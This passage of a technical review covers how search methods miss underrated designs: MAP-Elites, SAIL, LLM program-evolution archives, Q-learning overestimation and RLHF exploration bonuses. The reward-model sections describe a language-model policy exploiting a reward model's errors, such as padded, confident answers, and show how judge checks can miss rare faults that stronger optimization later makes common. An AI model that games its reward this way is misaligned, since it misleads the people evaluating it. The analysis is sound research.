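Kathuria and colleagues take the covariances from the surrogate Gaussian process, so the batch's variety depends on the same similarity assumption as the predictions. They also allow for measurement noise. If *a* is the ratio of a design's variance to the noise variance, the determinant for two equally uncertain designs becomes (1 + *a*)² − *r*²*a*². With very little noise (*a* = 100), the unrelated pair is still 8.7 times as likely as the near-copies. When the noise is as large as the uncertainty (*a* = 1), it is only 1.3 times as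 likely. The preference weakens because testing two near-copies is almost a repeat test, which is useful when results are noisy.

The determinant ignores predicted values, so choosing by it alone would mean measuring designs that are obviously poor. Kathuria and colleagues therefore choose the first design in each batch by an optimistic score and limit the others to a *relevance region*. A design is in this region if a generous upper bound on its value is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any design. In their experiments on artificial functions, robotics and the tuning of machine-learning models, random sampling from the process matched or beat the existing batch methods.

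The relevance region can exclude a false low. The ensemble described earlier predicted 3.0 for design C with a standard deviation of 0.41, while the best measured value was 7. If the optimistic score uses two standard deviations, the region's upper bound uses four, so C's upper bound is only 4.6. Batch expected improvement and local penalization can also miss C, because they move some measurements from the surrogate's highest peak to its other peaks, and C isn't on any predicted peak.

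### MAP-Elites

*Quality-diversity* algorithms look for many different kinds of good design instead of a single best one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known of these, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features that describe the type of design, such as the robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, whose cells are called *niches*. The algorithm then works as follows.

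1. Generate a set of random designs, and measure the performance and features of each.
2. Put each design into the cell that matches its features. If several designs belong in the same cell, keep only the best, which becomes the cell's *elite*.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, with the same chance for every filled cell, and make a slightly changed copy of its elite. The copy can also combine parts of two elites.
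4. Measure the copy's performance and features.
5. Put the copy into the cell that matches its features if the cell is empty or if the copy beats the current elite. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

The result is a map showing the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. A slow robot stays on the map until the search finds a faster one of the same type, and it is used as a parent as often as the fastest robot overall. If 100 cells are filled, each robot on the map is the parent of about 1% of new designs, while a search that always modifies its best design would never modify the other 99.

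Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The features were a network's total connection cost and how modular it was. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, an earlier quality-diversity method and random sampling, running each 20 times. MAP-Elites filled more of the map and found better networks across it. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary evolutionary algorithm selected only for performance.

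Mouret and Clune explain this by tracing the ancestry of the elites. Most elites came from a parent nearby on the map, but their longer lineages often passed through many distant regions. A mediocre network of one type could therefore be an ancestor of an excellent network of another. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they planned to redo all the experiments. The retina problem also favours the method, because they consider it deceptive, meaning that the path to the best design leads through poor ones.

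### A false low only has to win its own niche

MAP-Elites measures every new design, so it has no surrogate that could underestimate one. It does protect against the hot stove effect, because a poor early result doesn't end the search for better designs of that type. Combining niches with a surrogate extends this protection to unmeasured designs.

Suppose the six designs from the earlier example fall into three niches, and the campaign measures the design with the highest prediction in each.

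| Niche | Designs, with predicted and true values | Design measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A (8, 5), D (7, 4), B (6, 6) | A | 5 |
| 2 | E (5, 7) | E | 7 |
| 3 | C (3, 9), F (1, 1) | C | 9 |

Greedy selection measures A, D and B first, then settles on B. With niches, the campaign finds C in its first round, even though the surrogate still predicts only 3 for it, because C has to beat only F's prediction of 1. Under greedy selection, C has to beat B's measured 6.

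Yeh's power modules suggest how this could work in practice. The surrogate predicted a stress of about 22.6 MPa for the alumina design D18, more than twice the simulated value. But the only training design from the same corner of the space had a stress of 27.65 MPa. If that corner had been a niche, D18 would have looked like an improvement on the best design there. Simulating D18, or a neighbour with a lower predicted stress, would then have tested the surrogate's high stress predictions for the whole corner.

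### Searching a surrogate niche by niche

MAP-Elites needs a very large number of measurements. One earlier study, which built a collection of walking styles for a six-legged robot, used 20 million evaluations. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret mention it as their reason for adding a surrogate. Their method is surrogate-assisted illumination (SAIL), which Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, describe in these steps:

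1. Measure a starting sample spread evenly over the design space, and fit a Gaussian process to it.
2. Run MAP-Elites on the surrogate, with the predicted mean plus an exploration bonus as the performance score. This fills every niche with its most promising design and requires no measurements.
3. Choose a few niches spread evenly over the map, and measure the design in each.
4. Refit the surrogate, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
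5. Run MAP-Elites once more, using only the predicted mean, to get the surrogate's best guess for every niche.

Step 3 matters because it ignores how the niches rank against each other, so the campaign may measure a design from a niche that the surrogate rates as poor overall. Gaier and colleagues chose the exploration bonus over expected improvement for a similar reason. Expected improvement compares each design with the best value so far, so designs in weaker niches would score close to zero. For example, a design predicted to fall three standard deviations short of the best value has an expected improvement of 0.0004 standard deviations.

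They tested SAIL on the cross-section of a wing, using ten variables and a fast flow simulation. The goal was to minimize drag while keeping the lift and area of a known good shape. The two features were the height of the shape's highest point and its position along the cross-section. Each was divided into 25 ranges, giving 625 niches, of which 577 were possible. SAIL started with 50 measurements and added 10 per round up to a total of 1,000, which is fewer than two per niche.

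For comparison, CMA-ES ran separately in every niche, with 1,000 measurements each time. Over 20 repetitions, this took about 11.5 million measurements. SAIL's designs were very similar to the best that CMA-ES found and performed about as well as those from a typical single CMA-ES run. Plain MAP-Elites couldn't match SAIL even with 100,000 measurements.

When Gaier and colleagues simulated the designs on SAIL's final map, 90% of the drag predictions were within 5% of the simulated value. This test covered only designs that the surrogate favoured, so it could miss false lows. They therefore also tested the surrogate on the best designs from the CMA-ES runs, which hadn't used the surrogate. On these designs, its squared error was about a tenth that of a surrogate trained on evenly spread measurements. Versions of SAIL that used only the predicted mean or only the uncertainty also beat even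 spreading, but by less.

This is unusually direct evidence that a surrogate-guided search can learn about good designs it might otherwise have underrated. The case was an easy one, though, because shape designers had spent years refining the ten variables, and the two features were among those variables, so dividing up the features also divided up the design space. The same paper then tests SAIL without that advantage on the shells of recumbent bicycles, with curvature and volume as the features.

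### Training a neural network on diverse card decks

Gaussian processes become hard to use with hundreds of discrete choices. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2021) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network to design decks for a card game. A deck has 30 cards chosen from 180 candidates, and measuring one deck takes 200 simulated games. Performance is the average health advantage at the end of a game, and the features are average game length and average number of cards in hand.

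The network predicts all three quantities. In each round, MAP-Elites searches the network's predictions, and the simulator plays every deck in the resulting archive. The network trains again on the enlarged data, and the next search starts with an empty archive. The measured decks go into a separate archive, which is the final product. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is the sum of the health advantages of all the decks in the final archive, so it increases with both quality and variety.

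| Method | Best health advantage | Best win rate | Cells filled | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-Elites without a surrogate | 15.7 | 90.6% | 14.4% | 137 |
| Neural network, trained once on 10,000 random decks | 18.7 | 97.1% | 21.6% | 195 |
| Linear model, retrained each round | 20.1 | 96.2% | 27.9% | 276 |
| Neural network, retrained each round | 22.3 | 98.4% | 31.9% | 339 |

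A simple model that retrained on its own diverse picks did better than a neural network trained once on random decks, except on win rate, where all three surrogate methods were close to the maximum. The choice of training data seems to explain much of the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues reused the network from a completed run in a new search without further training, it did even better than a network that trained during the search.

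The experiment doesn't separate false highs from false lows. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of retraining mainly to correcting false highs, since the search finds decks that the network overrates and simulation then reveals the errors. The network gives no uncertainty estimate, so the search within each cell is greedy.

Starting every search with an empty archive also helped. When the search kept its old archive between rounds, it filled fewer cells and got a lower total score. Zhang and colleagues think each fresh search leaves different cells empty, so several searches together cover the space better than one long one.

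### Archives and islands in program search

Several systems now use archives like these to search for computer programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the loop they share. A language model reads one or more stored programs and writes a modified version, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the result goes into a database from which the system picks the next programs to modify. Because each program is actually run, there is usually no surrogate to underrate it. The danger is that the search abandons an approach because its first version scores badly.

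Many of these systems divide the stored programs into *islands*, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. In OpenEvolve, an open-source system, each island has its own MAP-Elites grid, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). A new program joins its parent's island and competes only with the program in its own cell. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also combines islands with MAP-Elites, but its developers have published few details.

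The features vary between systems. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for document-retrieval algorithms, uses a program's code length and its difference from the other programs. Its stated reason for the grid is that always modifying the best program would soon make the search stagnate. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the islands form a ring. The system occasionally shows each island's agent the best programs from the two neighbouring ones, and the agent decides whether to use them.

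Only some of the evidence tests these parts separately. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared three ways of deciding which programs to keep on a set of mathematical benchmark problems: a regular MAP-Elites grid, a version with irregular cells, and a simpler method that kept a fixed number of programs and admitted a new one only if it beat the worst of them. The paper reports that MAP-Elites was "clearly necessary" for beating AlphaEvolve's results, and that the version with irregular cells had the best average score and needed the fewest programs.

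Keeping islands too separate can also hurt performance. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied how often its system combined programs from different islands. Performance was worst when programs were combined only within their own island and best when half of the combinations crossed between islands, the highest share tested. The system also did much worse without the step that groups similar programs within each island. Both results come from a single task, but they suggest that islands are useful for preserving different ideas and that the search also has to combine those ideas.

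Other papers question how much the full search method adds, including *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) breaks OpenEvolve into its parts and finds that no one arrangement is best for every task. It also points out that OpenEvolve's grid supplies extra example programs for the language model to read but doesn't change which program the model is asked to modify. A program from a weak cell may therefore influence the search without ever having descendants.

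### Different designs are not always informative ones

Diversity measures how much designs differ from each other, not how uncertain the surrogate is about them. Two very different wings may both be close to wings that the campaign has already measured, so measuring them would add little information. In Feng's longer search, the rule that spread its picks most widely over the space did worse than greedy selection.

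The determinant depends on both the wings' standard deviations and the correlation between them. Two unrelated wings with standard deviations of 0.1 have a determinant of 0.0001. Two near-copies with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 have a determinant of 0.0975, so the process is 975 times as likely to choose them. But the standard deviations come from the surrogate, and they can be far too small where its predictions are wrong. Niches based on measured features are safer because they don't rely on the surrogate's estimate of its own errors.

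Niches depend on someone choosing the right features. Mouret and Clune describe earlier evolutionary searches for soft robots that rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, one of four available, and trying many settings did little to help. MAP-Elites can address this directly by making the amount of bone a feature, so that the search has to find the best robot for each amount. This is possible because the researchers had noticed that the material was rarely used, but a neglected variable that nobody has noticed is unlikely to become a feature.

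A varied map can also come from a narrow search. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the elites of a map probably sit close together in a small part of the design space, because high-performing designs have much in common even when they behave differently. This helps a search find more elites quickly. But it also means that a full map doesn't show that the campaign has explored the whole design space, because many designs from unvisited regions could belong in cells that are already full. An empty cell can mean either that no design has those features or that the search has failed to find one.

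A design with a falsely low prediction can still go unmeasured within its niche. If C shares a niche with E instead of F, the campaign measures E first and gets 7. C's prediction of 3 is then too low for the campaign to choose it, just as in greedy selection. Smaller niches make this less likely but require more measurements. With one niche for the whole space, the method is greedy selection, and with one niche per design, it measures everything. Adding features quickly moves the method towards measuring everything, since 25 ranges per feature give 625 niches for two features and 390,625 for four.

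If the surrogate also has to predict the features, it can put a design in the wrong niche. Zhang and colleagues ran a search on their trained network and then played the resulting decks in the simulator. Only 3% landed in their predicted cell, and the average deck was about 2.5 cells away. When the archive was rebuilt from the simulator's measurements, 44% of the decks kept a place. A deck that won a weak cell in the surrogate's archive may therefore face much stronger competition in its true cell.

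Spreading measurements across niches also leaves fewer for improving any one design. If it takes ten measurements to reach the best design in a niche, a WingBench budget of 32 is enough to finish three niches or to take one measurement in each of 32. Gaier and colleagues didn't expect SAIL to compete with CMA-ES at finding a single best design. SAIL is useful when engineers want the whole map or don't know which niche contains the best design.

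One compromise is to spread measurements out at first and concentrate them later, but the timing is hard to get right with a small budget. In Feng's first experiment, this approach did worse than selecting greedily throughout, although the surrogates already had at least 100 results and the test mostly rewarded correcting false highs. A campaign has more to gain from spreading out early if it starts with almost no data or if its best designs lie in a region the surrogate underrates.

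## Agents and reward models retrained on their own behaviour

An agent that learns by trial and error also chooses its own training data. Its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation, works like an acquisition rule. Its *value estimates*, which predict how much reward each action will bring, work like a surrogate. The agent tries the actions it overrates and learns how much reward they actually bring, but seldom tries the ones it underrates.

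### Corrective feedback

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the half of this process that works, in which trying an overrated action corrects its estimate. It starts with a bandit problem, where each action gives its reward immediately.

The *value error* tracks learning by averaging the gap between estimated and true values, weighted by how often the current policy takes each action. Like the errors on a greedy campaign's own picks, it can fall to zero while the value of an action the policy doesn't take is still underestimated.

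### When the target is itself an estimate

In most tasks an action also affects what the agent can do next. Q-learning, a standard method for such tasks, estimates the value of every action in every state, where a state is a situation the agent can be in. After each action, it moves the estimate towards the target

*r* + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

where *r* is the immediate reward and γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. If the estimate in the next state is too high, so is the target. Taking the action again then confirms the wrong value.

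Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. The agent starts at the root, moves to one of two middle states and then to one of four leaves, where it collects a reward and the trial ends. Suppose the agent knows that the best route on the left gives a reward of 4. It estimates a reward of 7 for one route on the right that actually gives 0, and its other estimates are all correct. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that each trial's targets are computed from the estimates held before that trial.

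| After trial | Estimate at the root | Estimate at the middle state | Estimate at the leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction moves up one level per trial, so the agent takes the worthless route three times before it switches to the left. In a bandit problem, the agent would have switched after one try.

A neural network can slow this down much further because it uses the same parameters for many states. The root appears in every trial and each leaf in only some, so the network tends to fit the root in ways that make its leaf estimates less accurate. If each update at the root pulls the bad leaf's estimate from 0 back to 90% of the root's estimate, the agent takes the worthless route 13 times before its estimate at the root falls below 4.

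Kumar and colleagues prove that the delay can be exponential. In a family of problems with 2^*H* states, Q-learning on its own data needs a number of rounds at least proportional to (1/γ)^*H*, even if the network can represent the true values almost perfectly and the data include every possible step. With γ = 0.9, (1/γ)^*H* is only about 8 for *H* = 20 (about a million states), but about 38,000 for *H* = 100.

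Updating the leaves first and working upwards would avoid the problem. DisCor approximates this order by giving less weight to steps whose targets are probably wrong. A second network estimates the error Δ in each target, and the step's weight is proportional to exp(−γΔ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the estimated error reduces the weight. On ten robot tasks learned together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than that of the method it modified, but the gain on easier standard tasks was small.

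Reweighting can only use steps the agent has already taken. In Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), Kumar and colleagues describe earlier work in which Q-learning seemed to do best when all states and actions had equal weight. They note that an agent can't get equally weighted data unless it observes every state and action at least once.

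### Overestimation and the fixes that lean low

Q-learning also creates its own overestimates. Its target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, so every update is subject to the optimizer's curse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) credit the first analysis of this bias to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. If *m* actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average. With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.74. The inflated estimate for one state then becomes part of the target for the state before it.

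Thrun and Schwartz attributed the overestimation to networks that were too inflexible to fit the true values, and in 2010 van Hasselt attributed it to random rewards. The 2016 paper shows that errors from any source are enough to cause it. It tested DQN, a Q-learning program with a deep neural network, on Atari video games. The games weren't random and the network was flexible, so neither earlier explanation should have mattered much. DQN still overestimated its own future scores, sometimes hugely, and in two games its actual scores fell when the overestimation began.

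van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish these errors from optimism in the face of uncertainty, because they appear only after an update, in what the paper calls "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

Double DQN reduces DQN's overestimation of action values by picking the best next action with one network and taking its value from an older copy of that network. If the two networks' errors were independent, an action that one overrated by chance would get an unbiased estimate from the other. This made DQN's estimates more accurate and raised its scores on several games.

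Choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another can make the target too low instead. Suppose the next state has two actions worth 1 and 0, and the first network picks the worse one 20% of the time. An unbiased second network then gives an average value of 0.8, although the best action is worth 1.

A later method, TD3, trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates. For any one action, if the networks' errors are independent and normal, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average, so the method underestimates uncertain actions the most. Suppose both networks give action X its true value of 5, while action Y is worth 7 and gets estimates of 8 and 4. An agent using the average would rate Y at 6, try it and discover its value, but an agent using the lower estimate rates Y at 4 and stays with X.

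Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024), in *SQT*, say that TD3's low estimates cause poor exploration, but they don't test this, and their own results suggest otherwise. Their method is even more pessimistic because it also subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the networks. On simulated walking robots, it beat TD3 by 32% on one task and 4% on another, and tied on a third. They suggest that caution helps because a bad action can make the robot fall. They ran each method only five times, and they added random noise to the agent's actions, which provides some exploration regardless of the estimates.

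### Reward models

Developers of language models use a related loop called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability e^*r*₁/(e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂). The language model, which is the policy here, then trains to write answers that score highly. In online versions, people compare the new answers and the reward model trains on those comparisons.

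Retraining can correct overestimates that the policy has exploited. If the reward model overrates long, confident answers, the policy writes more of them, and judges who notice the padding choose the shorter alternatives. If the judges don't notice, their labels are also wrong, and retraining reinforces the error. The three experiments described below can't show how often people would notice, because they used other models or an automatic checker as the judge.

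Training also pushes false lows out of sight. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(*r*/β)

Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 1 point below the alternatives, which are equally good. With β = 0.1, the trained policy gives it about once in 200,000 attempts. Judges almost never see it, so their choices can't correct the score.

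### Exploring on purpose

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online training can miss a better answer for a very long time. A prompt has two possible answers, worth 1 and ½, and the starting model gives the better one with a tiny probability ε. Each round compares two sampled answers. With probability at least 1 − 2ε, both are the worse answer, so the comparison provides no information. The chance of learning nothing in 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%.

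They set ε = e^(−*c*/β), where *c* is at most 1/8. With *c* = 1/8, the learner can be stuck for about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The wait depends on β because of how they chose ε. A real starting model doesn't become worse when developers weaken the penalty. More generally, the wait is inversely proportional to how often the starting model gives the better answer.

Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to training in which the policy learns directly from the comparisons and its own probabilities act as the reward model. The bonus favours policies that give less probability to answers already sampled from the starting model. In the proof, the learner chooses between the starting policy and the best one. Pairs of identical answers fit both equally well, and the proof breaks the tie in favour of the starting policy. The bonus instead favours the best policy,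 so the learner soon produces the better answer, which wins about 62% of its comparisons with the poor one.

XPO's guarantee doesn't require the starting model to give good answers often, but the bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO scored 29.4 on one chat benchmark, and the same training without a bonus scored 27.3. On another, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between repeated training runs, so chance could explain both gains.

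*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticizes existing guarantees for growing exponentially with some model parameters and derives a regret bound that is polynomial in all of them.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, find a flaw in the theory behind several earlier exploration bonuses. These bonuses encourage the reward model to give high scores that a policy could get while staying close to the starting model. A policy can get such scores most easily on answers the starting model already gives often. With the most common penalty for moving away from the starting model, the theoretical bonus does not change the final policy, and with some other penalties it favours familiar answers. The versions researchers ran use approximations that restore some exploration.

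Their replacement gives a stronger push to answers that the starting model rarely produces. They tested three variants of it:

| Training prompts | Test | Without a bonus | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General (Mistral model) | Win rate over the starting model | 78.4% | 79.7% to 81.0% |
| General (Llama model) | Win rate over the starting model | 73.1% | 74.3% to 75.0% |
| Hard maths (Qwen model) | MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
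| Hard maths (Qwen model) | OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| Hard maths (Qwen model) | AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

In the maths tests, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. For the hard maths run, Li and colleagues kept only prompts that the starting model had failed to solve in two tries, so correct answers were rare in its samples. The larger gains in that run would be expected if exploration helps most with rarely produced answers. But the runs also differ in model, judge and type of test, so rarity may not be the only reason. On general prompts, the variety of the sampled answers barely changed.

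*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases its exploration bonus on how uncertain the reward difference between two answers remains after all past comparisons, because the reward model's estimate for a rare answer isn't necessarily uncertain.

Bonuses can also reward answers that are merely strange. *CDE* (2025), which gives a bonus for answers that are surprising to the model, warns that an unchecked bonus may encourage inaccurate or low-quality ones, so it caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward. But if that reward comes from a model that underrates the answer, the cap also keeps the bonus small when a larger one would be most useful.

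The largest reported gain comes from choosing more carefully which answers to compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which answer in each pair a judge would prefer. The judge then sees the pair on which the networks disagree most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the method chose "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", because comparing two answers with the same meaning would provide almost no information.

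With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched the result of 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. Part of the gain came from updating the policy and reward model as results arrived, which does not require the ensemble. The paper's 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. The judge was a larger reward model trained on real human choices, so the experiment measures how well the method learns that model's preferences.

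The 16 candidates all come from the current policy, which limits what the ensemble can find. If the policy gives an answer once in a million attempts, that answer is among the candidates for about one prompt in 62,500.

### What clean results leave untested

Suppose a developer uses this loop as a safeguard, retraining until judges find no fault with the policy's answers. If the judges check 40,000 random answers and find no fault, the 3/*p* rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 13,000 answers are faulty. This bound applies only to that policy, on prompts like those in the sample, and to faults the judges can recognize.

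Stronger optimization can raise the rate sharply by reaching false highs that the current policy hasn't exploited. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 point above the rest. The probability formula gives these rates:

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers that are bad |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

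At β = 0.5, a sample of 40,000 answers has a 74% chance of containing no bad ones. If the developer then lowers β to 0.05 without collecting new comparisons, almost every answer is bad. A new type of prompt can have a similar effect if the policy is more likely to give the bad answer to it.

Developers' training prompts may be varied enough that the policy visits a wide range of behaviour without an exploration bonus. Varied contexts protect greedy learners in some linear problems, and learning from one prompt can carry over to another. Asghari and colleagues trained on 200,000 different prompts, covering writing, coding, maths and other topics, and measured success on 1,000 prompts outside the training set. The gains carried over to these prompts, though they came from the same collection. They note that earlier studies used a much more limited range of prompts and reported gains of 2 to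 5 times. Those studies also used other methods, and no run changed only the range of prompts, so the effect of variety is unknown.

Results on other kinds of task are mixed. Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on general prompts, and it solved 68% to 71% of a set of maths problems with their bonus, against 68% without it. Xie and colleagues also trained on general prompts. Their version without a bonus rose from 73.5% to 77.8% on school maths after one round of training, then fell to 72.9% after three, while its chat scores kept improving.

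Varied prompts help less when the reward model makes the same mistake on all of them. If it underrates short answers to every kind of question, the policy will write long answers to all of them, and even 200,000 prompts will produce few short answers to compare.
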